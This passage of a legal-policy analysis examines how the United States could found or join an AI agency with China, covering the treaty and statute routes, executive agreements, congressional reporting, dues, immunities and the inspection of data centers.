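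Ackerman and Golove also rely on history. They accept that practice in the first 150 years was mostly against them, but they argue that the rule changed during and after the New Deal. Between the late 1930s and 1945, the President, Congress and the courts came to accept approval by both houses as an alternative, and the public turned away from isolationism. In 1945 the House passed a constitutional amendment to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority of each house, but it went no further. Hathaway, in *Treaties' End* (2008), reports that it failed partly because many in Congress thought they could get the same result by statute. An opponent can argue that the failure counts against the change, because the Constitution has an amendment procedure and this proposal did not complete it.

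Early practice does not clearly support either side. In 1844 the Senate rejected a treaty to annex Texas by 35 votes to 16. The following year Congress annexed Texas by joint resolution, which passed the Senate by 27 to 25. A statute appears to have succeeded where a treaty had failed, but defenders of the Treaty Clause can point out that the Constitution separately allows Congress to admit new states.

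On Tribe's view, the United States should have joined NAFTA, the World Trade Organization and the Bretton Woods institutions by treaty. Golove disputed this in *Against Free-Form Formalism* (1998), but Peck still described congressional-executive agreements as having "dubious constitutionality" in *Withdrawing from NAFTA* (2019).

John Yoo, another law professor, proposed in 2001 that an agreement's subject should determine how it is approved. If Congress can regulate the subject at home, as it can commerce, Yoo thinks the agreement must go through both houses, because the same body should make the law on a subject whether or not a foreign government is involved. He would require a treaty when the subject lies outside Congress's powers, or when the President and Congress both have a claim to it, as they do over much of defense. This theory would be awkward to apply to an AI agency, because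 one charter might cover both kinds of subject. Inspections of OpenAI would be a matter of commerce and need a statute, while a ceiling on the models the armed forces may train would probably need a treaty. A federal appeals court found the approach "unhelpful", since judges would have to sort subjects they know little about.

Hathaway goes further than Ackerman and Golove and argues that statutes are better than treaties for nearly every purpose. She traces the two-thirds rule to regional bargains at the founding, including the concerns of slaveholding states, and finds that almost no other country has a similar rule. A statute gives the House a vote, keeps a small minority from blocking the agreement, and can change domestic law at the same time. The ability to change domestic law would matter most for an AI agency with power over companies, because a treaty might bind the President abroad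 while Congress refused to pass the law needed to make companies comply. But Hathaway's argument covers only agreements that Congress approves after seeing the text, and she does not regard permission given in advance as a substitute for a treaty.

An advantage of the two-thirds rule for treaties is that it forces a President to win over part of the other party. A limit on AI that passed with a bare majority under fast-track rules could be undone after the next election. The Senate's 60-vote requirement for ending debate gives some of the same protection, unless one party holds 60 seats.

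The courts are unlikely to decide whether the agreement must be a treaty. In 2001 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit claiming that NAFTA should have been one, holding that the choice was a "political question" for Congress and the President. For trade agreements, the two branches have settled on statutes. For other subjects the State Department weighs eight factors, and Hathaway finds that only two of them help much in choosing between a treaty and a statute: what the United States has done with similar agreements, and what Congress prefers. There is no earlier AI agency to serve as a precedent, so Congress's preference would matter a great deal. If a majority of senators felt that the statute bypassed their treaty power, they could vote it down.

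### Limits on AI as limits on arms

Senators would resist using a statute most strongly if they saw the agreement as arms control. Louis Henkin, a leading scholar of foreign relations law, thought treaties and agreements approved by statute were generally interchangeable, but even he warned that doubts might arise over using a statute for a major alliance or a disarmament agreement.

Congress dealt with part of this question in 1961, in the law that set up an arms control agency. The rule, now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, prohibits any action under that law "or any other Act" that would oblige the country to reduce or limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in a "militarily significant manner", unless it is authorized by a treaty or further legislation by Congress. The rule covered all reductions and limits until 1994, when Congress narrowed it to militarily significant ones.

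The section therefore permits arms control by statute. It mainly stops officials from treating an older, general law as permission to give up weapons. It is less clear whether the section also restrains a President who claims to act on constitutional authority alone, because the prohibition refers to action under an act of Congress.

Whether a limit on training AI would fall under this rule depends on whose models it covered, because the rule concerns the armaments "of the United States". A cap on the computing power that OpenAI or Anthropic may use for a commercial model would limit private companies, and a commercial model is not an armament in the ordinary sense, even if a soldier could use it. The same chapter of the U.S. Code broadly defines arms control as covering "armaments of all kinds", but the definitions do not explain what an armament is. A nearby section, on the information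 that other agencies must give the State Department, lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments, which suggests that Congress did not consider them the same.

If the ceiling also bound the Pentagon, so that the armed forces could not train or deploy a model to guide weapons or plan attacks, the agreement would limit armaments on most readings, and probably in a militarily significant way. Even a ceiling only on civilian training could hold back the military, because the armed forces buy AI from private companies. A lawyer for the administration could argue that this is only a side effect, while a hostile senator could argue that it is the whole purpose of signing with China.

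Negotiators could avoid most of the problem by exempting military models, but this would leave a large loophole, since each government would suspect the other of moving its most advanced training into military programs. If the ceiling did cover the military, it would be safer for the President to ask Congress for a statute that plainly authorizes it. If the agency could set limits itself, the statute would also have to cover limits it had not yet adopted, or Congress would have to vote on each new one.

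The Senate has tried to rule out approval by ordinary statute. When it approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements to reduce American arms in a militarily significant way should be treaties. The declaration did not repeal the 1961 law and does not bind later Senates. But it gives any senator who opposes a statute approving such an agreement a respectable reason to vote no.

### The missile agreement of 1972

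Congress has approved a major arms agreement with a rival by statute. In May 1972 President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, a treaty limiting missile defenses and an interim agreement that froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and in submarines. The Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes the freeze as a holding action, meant to last five years while the two sides negotiated a more complete agreement.

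The State Department recommended sending the missile defense treaty to the Senate and the interim agreement to both houses, reasoning that the interim agreement was limited in scope and duration. The House approved the interim agreement in August by 330 votes to 7, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*.

In the Senate, Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, objected that the freeze left the Soviet Union ahead. A newspaper editorial reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972) gave the totals as 2,130 Soviet missiles and 1,710 American ones. Jackson knew he could not defeat the agreement, so he offered an amendment about the next one, as the blog Arms Control Wonk (2009) explains. The amendment "urges and requests" the President to seek a future treaty that would not leave the United States with lower limits than the Soviet Union. The Nixon administration supported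 it, and the Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 (Voteview, *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824*). The House accepted the amended resolution by 308 votes to 4, Nixon signed it on September 30, and the agreement took effect three days later.

Jackson's amendment did not change the text Moscow had signed, so nobody had to reopen the talks. It gave Jackson a standard for judging the next agreement, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 set equal overall limits for the two sides. Congress could easily add a similar request to an AI statute, for example that no future limit leave American companies with less computing power than Chinese ones.

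The 1972 vote is of limited use as a precedent for avoiding the two-thirds rule. Only two senators voted against the agreement, a short freeze, so it would have passed easily as a treaty. The Senate has never let a President use a statute to approve an arms agreement that more than a third of its members opposed. A temporary limit on AI training, with a fixed end date and a promise to negotiate a permanent treaty, would fit the precedent best.

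### The reactor agreement with China

The United States has also made a binding agreement with China on a dangerous technology, nuclear energy, under rules that Congress wrote. American companies cannot sell reactors or nuclear fuel abroad without a nuclear cooperation agreement, and the Atomic Energy Act specifies what such an agreement must contain. The President submits the agreement to Congress, and it can take effect after 90 days of session unless Congress passes a joint resolution against it, which the President can veto. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* classifies these as congressional-executive agreements, although they can take effect without a vote in Congress.

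President Reagan submitted the first such agreement with China to Congress on July 24, 1985, the day after officials signed it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015), China had "adamantly refused" to accept international inspections of what it bought. The agreement instead provided for exchanges of information and visits by American officials, on terms to be worked out later.

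Members of Congress were more worried that China was helping Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. The administration replied that China had given assurances, but these were largely oral. Representative Edward Markey told a House committee that the American negotiator had written down his own understanding of China's policy, and that Chinese officials had reportedly nodded. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding on military AI would invite the same complaint.

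In December 1985 Congress approved the agreement with conditions, by a voice vote in the Senate and 307 to 112 in the House. Before any exports could begin, the President had to certify that the arrangements for checking on peaceful use would be effective, that China had supplied more information about its policy on the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the United States remained free to refuse China permission to reprocess used fuel. He then had to send Congress a report and wait until Congress had been in session for another 30 days.

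The agreement took effect on December 30, 1985, but Reagan never made the certifications, so American companies could not use it. After the Chinese army killed demonstrators around Tiananmen Square in 1989, Congress suspended nuclear cooperation by law and required another certification. Clinton (1998) certified in *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* that China had met the conditions, and the last waiting period ended on March 18, 1998, almost 13 years after Reagan sent the agreement to Congress. By then China had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tightened its export controls and promised to end nuclear cooperation with Iran.

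Supporters could argue that the conditions worked, since China's behavior had improved, though China had other reasons to change. A similar delay would do much more harm to an AI agency. Reactors take years to build and their designs change slowly, but an agency that waited 13 years for permission to inspect data centers would be useless. Congress could impose a similar condition by requiring the President to certify, for example, that China had stopped stealing American model weights. A President might be unable to certify this honestly, and Beijing could not know when the United States would start meeting its obligations.

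The renewal went much faster. President Obama submitted a new 30-year agreement in April 2015, and the review period ended on July 31. Senators Marco Rubio and Tom Cotton introduced a resolution against the agreement, but the Senate never voted on it. This time opponents, not supporters, had to assemble a majority in Congress, and they would have needed two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto.

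## Joining on the President's authority alone

A President who expects to lose a vote in Congress can try to found an AI agency without its approval, through either a nonbinding commitment or a sole executive agreement. A sole executive agreement is binding but rests only on the President's powers under Article II of the Constitution.

Binding and nonbinding agreements can look alike, since officials may sign both with the same ceremony. Lawyers tell them apart mainly by the wording. A binding agreement usually says that the parties "shall" do something and explains when it enters into force, while a nonbinding one tends to say that they "intend" to. Duncan Hollis, a law professor who once worked in the State Department's treaty office, points out in *GAO Goes After State (Again) for Treaty Practice* (2026) that a government can usually end a nonbinding commitment immediately, and that breaking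 one brings no legal sanction, though it can bring political pressure.

Hardly anyone disputes that the President can make nonbinding commitments. The President's power to make binding agreements on executive authority alone is more contested, and Presidents have used it sparingly. A draft chapter posted on The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's blog, cites a study of agreements from 1946 to 1972, which found that only 5.5 percent rested solely on executive authority.

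The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026) lists recent agreements for which the State Department cited Article II alone. They cover American troops in Ecuador, classified information shared with Italy and Estonia, and a joint investment fund with Ukraine. The fund is the closest to an agency, because two governments run it together. But it is a partnership under Delaware law, and the United States had been arming Ukraine.

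### What the Supreme Court has allowed

No clause of Article II gives the President a general power to conduct foreign relations, although the State Department often cites such a power. The Supreme Court has upheld sole executive agreements in a few cases, all about old financial claims.

When Franklin Roosevelt recognized the Soviet government in 1933, Moscow agreed as part of the deal to hand over its claims to the American assets of Russian companies it had nationalized. Washington then sued the executors of August Belmont, a New York banker, for money that a Russian metal works had deposited with him before the revolution. In *United States v. Belmont* (1937), the Supreme Court held that the agreement did not need the Senate's consent, and that New York could not use its own policy against confiscation to block it. *United States v. Pink* (1942) applied the same rule to the assets of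 a Russian insurance company, which New York's superintendent of insurance was holding. In both cases the Court tied the agreement to the President's power to recognize foreign governments. An agreement to found an AI agency with China would have no such tie, since the United States recognized Beijing in 1979.

Jimmy Carter went further in January 1981 to free the American hostages in Iran. He agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to a new international tribunal, which sits in The Hague. Dames & Moore, an engineering company that was trying to collect about $3.4 million for work on an Iranian nuclear project, sued to keep its case in American courts. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Court found no statute that expressly let the President suspend such claims. It upheld the suspension anyway, largely because Presidents had settled claims this way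 for generations and Congress had accepted it. The Court stressed that its decision was narrow, but the case is still useful to a President who wants an AI agency, because Carter had created a standing international body with a hostile government without a vote in Congress.

*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. The Clinton administration had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims. The agreement had no clause overriding state law, but the Court struck down California's law by 5 votes to 4 because it interfered with the President's policy. A President might cite this case if California's rules for AI developers interfered with an agreement with China.

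None of these decisions lets a President override an act of Congress. In 1953 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an executive agreement with Canada on potato imports because the agreement bypassed a procedure Congress had set. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court described the settlement of claims as a narrow practice and refused to let George W. Bush order the Texas courts to obey a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

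A President therefore has fairly strong legal support for settling claims alone, and much less for joining an agency alone. As the American Law Institute's draft explains, courts give weight to a practice when it is long-standing and both branches seem to accept it. Presidents have joined few organizations without Congress, and Congress has passed a law on the subject.

### The limit in section 2672(a)

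Section 2672(a) of Title 22, which dates from 1956, lets the Secretary of State arrange for the United States to take part in international activities that no treaty or special act covers. But under a proviso in that section of the U.S. Code, *Participation in international activities; restriction; expenses*, the subsection gives the Secretary no power to make the country a member of an international organization, or to keep it involved in such a body's work for longer than a year unless Congress approves.

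The best argument for setting this limit aside is that its wording only describes what one subsection does not authorize and does not forbid the President to join anything. Just Security's *Expert Q&A on the Charter of the Board of Peace* (2026) explains that an administration may regard the limit as irrelevant if it relies on the President's constitutional powers instead of the State Department's authorities.

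Section 2672(a) contains no prohibition as direct as those Congress has written elsewhere. Under a 1913 law, which appears in the U.S. Code as *President's participation in international congresses restricted* (2011), the Executive "shall not extend or accept any invitation" to an international congress without specific legal authority. Another statute bars the United States from joining the International Criminal Court except by treaty.

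An administration could also deny that the new body is an international organization. If two governments set up a forum without legal personality, the United States arguably has no membership to accept. Alternatively, the administration could argue that Congress approved the body indirectly by funding it.

Opponents would reply that the limit makes little sense unless Congress believed in 1956 that joining an organization required its approval. They could also cite Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 test, under which a President's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. The dispute then depends on whether a limit on one subsection shows that Congress opposed joining without its approval. A plain reading slightly favors the President. The courts might never decide, because few people could show that American membership had injured them.

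The State Department's expenses are a more practical difficulty. The same section funds activities under subsection (a), so the one-year limit would apply again if officials used that money for travel and meetings.

### From the Solar Alliance to the Board of Peace

The United States joined the International Solar Alliance in 2021. India and France had launched it six years earlier to spread solar power, mainly in sunny, poorer countries. According to Just Security, Congress did not approve the founding agreement. Members choose which activities to join and owe the alliance no money. The law did not yet require the State Department to publish its legal basis for such an agreement. The decision to join appears to have attracted little notice in Congress.

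The alliance is a precedent for an advisory agency because it is a permanent organization with voluntary funding and no power over its members. But it already existed when the United States joined, its other members were about a hundred friendly or neutral countries, and its subject did not involve secrets. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave.

In the same month, President Trump used his own authority to found the Board of Peace. He signed its charter in Davos on January 22, and the White House announced that he had "formally ratified" it. The board's immediate task was to oversee his peace plan for Gaza, but the charter allows it to work wherever conflict threatens. The charter also gives Trump, as chairman, unusual personal power. In a letter to Secretary of State Marco Rubio, two senior House Democrats, Raskin and Meeks (2026), noted that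 he chooses the executive board, can veto its decisions and has final authority to interpret the charter.

Member states promise much less. They must support the board's operations only as far as their own laws allow, and they do not have to join any particular mission. The board has no jurisdiction inside a member's territory without that member's consent. Funding is voluntary, although a state that gives $1 billion in the first year is exempt from the usual three-year limit on membership. Because the duties are so light, Just Security called it plausible that the President could accept the charter alone.

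The administration has said little about its legal basis for joining the Board of Peace. On January 16 Trump signed an executive order, *Designating the Board of Peace as a Public International Organization* (Federal Register, 2026), that gave the board legal immunities. The order cites the Constitution and a 1945 immunities law, which covers only organizations the United States takes part in under a treaty or an act of Congress. The order states that the board qualifies but names no treaty or act that authorizes U.S. participation. Government lawyers could perhaps point to the United Nations Security Council, which welcomed the board in November 2025, though only for Gaza. An AI agency would not have the Council's support at the start.

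Congress has neither approved the board nor stopped it. In April, Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, introduced a bill to deny the board federal money and immunities. The U.S. Senate's *PEACE Act* (2026) also declares that the United States should take part in international organizations only when a statute explicitly permits it, which would rule out joining an AI agency on the President's authority alone. An AI agency could easily avoid some of Kelly's other objections. The bill criticizes charters that let a chairman decide who may join, dissolve the organization or stay in office indefinitely, and no AI agency needs such a chairman.

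In a June letter that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) published, Jeanne Shaheen, the committee's senior Democrat, asked Rubio to name the treaty or act of Congress that authorized the board. In August, Raskin and Meeks were still asking under what authority Trump had signed the charter.

Congress had more effect when the administration needed money. Trump pledged $10 billion at the board's first meeting in February, but the CBS News report *Trump says U.S. will contribute $10 billion to Board of Peace* (2026) noted that the source of the funds was unclear. The State Department then tried to transfer $50 million and, according to Raskin and Meeks, withdrew the transfer after members of Congress asked questions it could not answer. The Office of Senator Mark Kelly wrote in *Kelly Introduces Bill to Block Unauthorized Funding for Trump's "Board of Peace"* that the administration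 had already moved $1.25 billion. Shaheen, Raskin and Meeks did not repeat this figure, so it is best treated with caution.

The board has survived but has achieved less than Trump promised. It had 27 member states in August, according to JNS (2026), a news agency that covers Israel. At the end of November it was still trying to bring an international force into Gaza and disarm Hamas, according to Kelemen's *The latest from the Board of Peace* (2026). Trump met its senior members at the White House on November 30 amid frustration within his administration, according to Xinhua's *Trump meets Gaza "Board of Peace" members amid stalled peace plan* (2026).

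The episode shows that a President can announce a new international organization, sign its charter and recruit members before Congress reacts. It is weaker evidence that Congress has accepted the practice, because Trump's party controlled both chambers and most Republicans had little reason to embarrass him over Gaza. Republicans would be less willing to tolerate an agency with China, and Democrats will run the Foreign Relations Committee from January.

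### Two boards with China

The President has already set up joint institutions with Beijing. After the May summit, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi had "chartered two new institutions", a US-China Board of Trade and a US-China Board of Investment. The trade board will let the two governments manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and the investment board will give them a forum for discussing investment.

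The announcement does not list duties for either side in these boards, and it mentions no legal authority, staff, office or budget. The boards therefore look like regular meetings with a formal name, which the President can arrange through ordinary diplomacy without a vote in Congress. The trade board appeared again in the Chinese list of results from Xi's visit in September, next to the plan for reciprocal tariff cuts, so both governments still meant to use it. That falls well short of proof that the board is a working institution, and the September list had nothing comparable on investment.

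Trump and Xi could follow this precedent and create a US-China Board of AI on the same terms, and it would be hard to argue that section 2672(a) applied to it. But Congress has already given the President powers he can use to carry out agreements made through the trade board. If the two sides agree to lower tariffs, Trump can often do his part by reversing tariffs he imposed under existing trade laws. If an AI board agreed on limits for companies, he would have no comparable statute to rely on.

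### A signature in Vilnius

The United States has also signed a binding agreement on AI but has not joined it. The Biden administration signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in Vilnius in September 2024, along with Britain, the European Union and several other governments. The Council of Europe is a human rights organization separate from the European Union, and the United States helped negotiate the text as an observer.

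The convention requires its parties to make sure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. American negotiators wanted each country to decide for itself how to handle private companies, and they largely succeeded. A party may apply the convention's rules to companies directly or deal with the risks through other measures. The convention does not cover national security activities.

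Biden left office four months after the signing, and the United States has not ratified the convention. A signature obliges a government only to avoid defeating the purpose of an agreement while it decides whether to ratify. If a President signed an AI charter with China but the United States did not ratify it, China would have about the same commitment from the United States as the Council of Europe has now.

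### What the executive must tell Congress

The Case-Zablocki Act requires the executive branch to inform Congress of agreements that Congress has not approved, but it does not give Congress a vote on them. Congress passed it in 1972, after a Senate subcommittee discovered military agreements that the executive branch had made without telling it. Under a 2022 amendment that took effect in September 2023, the State Department must send congressional leaders and the two foreign affairs committees a monthly list of new executive agreements, with their texts. It must describe the legal authority for each agreement and, if that authority is Article II, explain why. The department must publish each agreement within 120 days after it takes effect, unless it is classified.

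The amendment also covered nonbinding commitments for the first time, but only "qualifying" ones. A commitment qualifies if it could reasonably have a significant effect on American foreign policy. The factors in the State Department's rules include how much the commitment matters to relations with another country, whether it creates a new risk for the nation, and whether Congress or the public is interested in it. A commitment also qualifies if the chair or senior minority member of either committee writes to the Secretary of State about it. In April 2025, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee used this power to request the text of the arrangement under which El Salvador detained people deported from the United States, and Rubio later supplied the diplomatic notes.

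The Super Intelligence Dialogue would almost certainly qualify. If it became operative in September 2026, the department owed Congress a report by the end of October and should publish the text by late January 2027. The department might argue that there is no text to publish because each government issued its own list.

The understanding on military AI that Bessent described after Shenzhen may not be covered by the act at all. The act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service finds no equally clear rule for nonbinding oral commitments. The act also has a broad exemption for nonbinding instruments, which need not go to Congress if officials make them or carry them out under the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies. That exemption could easily cover a promise to keep humans involved in military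 operations or an incident channel between the two militaries.

The exemption may cover most nonbinding agreements. Three law professors who sued for records learned that the Pentagon had identified more than 6,000 of them (Nixon 2026, *Congress Can't Police the Foreign Deals It Doesn't Know About*). The State Department reported 88 nonbinding instruments to Congress over 18 months, by Hollis's count.

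Even where the law applies, the executive branch often breaks it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the 311 agreements and nonbinding instruments that the State Department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. GAO's *International Commitments* (2026) found that 90 reached Congress late. One agreement from early November 2024 did not arrive until the end of March 2025. The department met the publication deadline only about half the time, and it published the information on four web pages that nobody could search together.

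The auditors also found that the department had used one standard paragraph, about the President's power to represent the nation, as the legal basis for the nonbinding instruments. A standard sentence assured Congress that carrying them out would require no new laws. That assurance would matter a great deal for an AI agency, because members of Congress would want to know early whether keeping a promise to China required a new law. The department accepted five of the seven recommendations but refused to make other agencies confirm that they had reported everything.

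Hollis thinks compliance has worsened since the audit period ended, and notes that the publisher of the website Lawfare has sued over agreements on deportation, defense and trade that the administration has not published or explained. The executive branch faces few consequences for sending agreements to Congress late. Congress has twice cut off money for agreements it had not received, in the late 1980s and again from 2005 to 2007, but each time the funding resumed once the text arrived. Nixon proposes making the cutoff automatic and requiring a vote to lift it.

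### What a President could found alone

The President could join an advisory agency without Congress, and the safest way to found one is probably a nonbinding charter. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together the world's main financial regulators, has such a charter. The G20 governments created it in 2009, and its members take on no legal obligations under the charter. It still has a permanent staff in Basel, and American and Chinese officials both sit on it. In 2013 it became an association under Swiss law, so it can own property and sign contracts without a treaty. A joint AI body could be set up the same way, with staff on loan from existing government offices.

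A sole executive agreement could give the same agency legal personality under international law, and Beijing might value that as a sign of commitment. The Solar Alliance and the Board of Peace suggest that a President could do this without being stopped, as long as the charter imposed no dues and let each member decide what to contribute. But the agreement would start a dispute over section 2672(a) that a nonbinding charter avoids, and an agency that only gives advice would gain little from it.

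The President could sign the charter of an inspecting agency too, but could not carry out most of its terms alone. Dues and immunities depend on Congress. Nothing in the Supreme Court's decisions on executive agreements suggests that a President can give foreign inspectors a right to enter a private company. Inspectors would therefore have to rely on voluntary access. The President could open some government computing centers to them, and developers could volunteer access, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done for American government testers. But a company that volunteers can also refuse an inspection, perhaps when it matters most.

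The President mostly cannot join a limit-setting agency on his own authority, with a partial exception for limits on the government's own AI. When the 1972 missile freeze expired in October 1977, the United States and the Soviet Union were still negotiating a replacement, so each announced that it would keep to the old limits if the other did. The Carter administration treated this as a statement of policy that needed no approval from Congress. Trump and Xi could declare parallel limits on military AI in the same way, as commanders of their own forces, although neither could easily check what the other was doing.

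The President has less control over commercial models, because the companies that train them do not work for him. The White House can ask OpenAI or Google to stay under a limit on computing power, and they may agree. But an executive agreement with China would not by itself make it illegal for them to exceed that limit.

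## Money, immunities and power over AI companies

A President could formally found an AI agency with China, but to function, the agency would also need funding, legal protection for its staff and some power over the companies that train advanced models. Nearly all of this requires legislation, so Congress would still have to pass laws even if a treaty won 67 votes in the Senate.

### Dues

The Constitution forbids the Treasury to pay out money that Congress has not appropriated. A treaty can oblige the United States to pay dues, but lawyers generally agree that it cannot appropriate the money. Both houses of Congress have to appropriate it, normally every year, in the bill that funds the State Department. If they refuse, the United States still owes the dues but does not pay them.

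An advisory agency would depend on voluntary contributions, but Congress would still have to appropriate any money the United States gave. The State Department has an account for voluntary contributions to international organizations. According to Just Security, Congress put more than $400 million into it for 2025 and then canceled the money at the Trump administration's urging. The administration requested nothing for the account for 2026. Lending the agency staff from existing offices would avoid this problem.

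Congress has often withheld dues to change what an organization does. A 1982 law in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code bars payment to UNESCO, the United Nations cultural organization, if it licenses journalists or censors the press. In 1985 Congress cut its payments to the United Nations from 25 to 20 percent of the budget until large contributors got more say over spending. The unpaid bills grew for years. A 1999 law, negotiated by Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden, released $926 million in stages as the United Nations met American conditions. One condition was a smaller American share of the budget, which the other members largely conceded.

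US law can also cut off funding automatically. Under laws passed in 1990 and 1994, the United States must stop paying any United Nations body that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO did so in 2011, the Obama administration had to stop paying immediately, although it opposed the cutoff. Two years later, the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's general conference. Congress could easily write a similar law for an AI agency, requiring the United States to stop paying if, for example, an inspector passed a company's secrets to Beijing. UNESCO had almost 200 other members to support it, but if the United States and China split an AI agency's budget equally, a cutoff would halve its income and leave it dependent on China.

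Congress can also fund an international body whose treaty the Senate has rejected. It helps pay for the commission in Vienna that monitors for nuclear explosions, although the Senate rejected the test ban treaty in 1999.

### Immunities

The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 lets the President issue an executive order giving an organization legal personality in the United States and the same immunity from lawsuits as a foreign government. The organization's staff and files also get the protections usual for international organizations.

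A judge could decide that Trump's order for the Board of Peace had no legal effect, because the International Organizations Immunities Act requires a treaty or an act of Congress "authorizing such participation or making an appropriation for such participation". An AI agency that the President joined without either would have the same problem.

Because of the reference to appropriations, a single line in a spending bill that paid for American participation in a named AI agency would both supply money and let the President grant immunities. Supporters could add the line to a thousand-page bill that Congress had to pass, though opponents could remove it the next year.

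The agency could qualify for immunities under the International Organizations Immunities Act with only two member countries. The organizations listed in the U.S. Code include the International Joint Commission, through which the United States and Canada manage shared waters, and a research foundation that the United States runs with Israel. Congress has also extended the act to bodies that would not otherwise qualify. It allowed the same immunities for Hong Kong's trade offices, and President Clinton granted them on June 30, 1997, the day before Britain returned Hong Kong to China.

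The President can withdraw these immunities at any time and for any reason, so Beijing might want them in the charter as well. American companies would worry instead that the immunities protect the agency too much. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held that people can sue an international organization over its commercial activities, as they can a foreign government. Inspecting a data center is probably not a commercial activity, so a developer whose model weights leaked through an inspector might be unable to sue the agency. The FBI also could not search the agency's files to investigate the leak.

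### Promises that bind the country but not its companies

*Medellín v. Texas*, the case about President Bush's order to the Texas courts, is also the leading case on when an international promise has legal force in American courts. José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row for murder. The police had not told him he could contact his consulate, although a treaty required them to. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of other Mexicans in the same position. The United States had promised in the United Nations Charter to comply with that court's decisions.

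The Supreme Court agreed that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held 6–3 that it did not bind Texas. A treaty is domestic law only if Congress passes implementing legislation or the treaty's text shows that it takes effect directly. The Court read the promise to comply as a promise that the political branches would act later. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

If an AI charter required each member to "ensure" that its companies stayed under a ceiling on computing power, OpenAI could exceed the ceiling without breaking any American law, and the United States would then have broken its promise to China. Negotiators could try to write a treaty that took effect directly as American law, with a clause addressed to companies instead of governments. But the Senate often declares that a treaty does not take effect directly, and a treaty is thought unable to create a crime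 without a statute.

The Congressional Research Service notes that international agreements usually need no new legislation, because federal agencies can carry them out with powers they already have. But agencies' existing powers over AI developers are limited.

### Limits adopted after the vote

American courts might also refuse to enforce limits that an agency adopts after Congress approves its charter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed plan for such an agency from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence. The United States and China would be the first members of the agency's governing council. The agreement would ban training runs that use more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations and require approval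 and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. These thresholds could change after the agreement took effect, because better algorithms let developers train more capable models with the same amount of computing.

An American court has considered decisions of this kind in a case about methyl bromide, a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop making and using it by 2005, but the protocol's parties could allow exemptions for critical uses. In 2004 they allowed the United States 8,942 metric tons for 2005, of which 7,659 could be newly made. They also said countries should take existing stocks into account.

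The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then allowed the full 7,659 tons of new production without subtracting the stocks, which seem to have been at least as large as the American exemption. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, arguing that the parties' decisions were law because Congress had told the EPA to act consistently with the protocol.

The D.C. Circuit rejected this argument in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006). It held that the decisions were political commitments, which other governments could enforce only "at the negotiating table". If they were law, the court reasoned, Congress would have either handed lawmaking to an international body or let a treaty be changed without the Senate's consent. The judges imagined a treaty with France and Germany to save fuel. If diplomats later agreed on a 45-mile-an-hour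 speed limit, they wrote, nobody would think that American law had changed.

Suppose the council in the plan by Scher and colleagues lowered the threshold for its ban to 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Under the court's reasoning, an American company that used five times that number would break no American law unless Congress had provided for the change.

The decision does not settle the question, because it comes from one appeals court and a concurring judge stressed how narrow it was. The protocol had left the details of the exemptions to later meetings, which made it an agreement to agree. A charter could state clearly that the council's limits bind members, and Congress could pass a law requiring companies to obey them. Congress did something close to this in 1990, when it wrote the protocol into the Clean Air Act and included the tighter limits, or "adjustments", that the parties might adopt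 later. The court did not have to decide whether that was constitutional, because both sides agreed that the exemption decisions were not adjustments.

In 1998 Congress ordered the EPA to phase out the pesticide methyl bromide on a schedule no stricter than the Montreal Protocol's as it stood on October 21 of that year. That provision would not have bound American farmers to a stricter schedule if the parties had later adopted one.

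The safest design would have an American department, such as Commerce, turn each new AI limit into a regulation. Congress would set the standard that a limit had to meet, and the department would decide whether the council's number met it. The Supreme Court has long let Congress give federal agencies broad power of this kind, and did so again in 2025. But a new regulation can take a year or more, companies could challenge it in court, and a less friendly administration could decline to issue it. China would be relying on the department as well as on the American delegate's vote.

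### An inspector at an American data center

Congress could not give foreign inspectors an unlimited right of entry. The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that federal safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner turns them away. The Court exempts a few industries with a long history of close regulation, such as gun dealing and mining, but AI development has no such history.

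Congress dealt with this problem in a 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. It passed the law 18 months after the Senate voted on the convention, and President Clinton did not issue the order assigning duties under it until June 1999. Several of the law's rules on warrants and inspection teams would work differently at a data center.

| Rule for chemical plants | Effect if Congress copied it for AI |
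|---|---|
| The government first asks for consent, which the owner or operator may refuse for any reason. | The company that runs a data center and the developer that rents it might both claim the right to refuse. |
| For a routine inspection, a judge issues a warrant if the site is on the declared list and inspectors chose it by the agreed method. | This could work well if developers had to declare their large data centers. |
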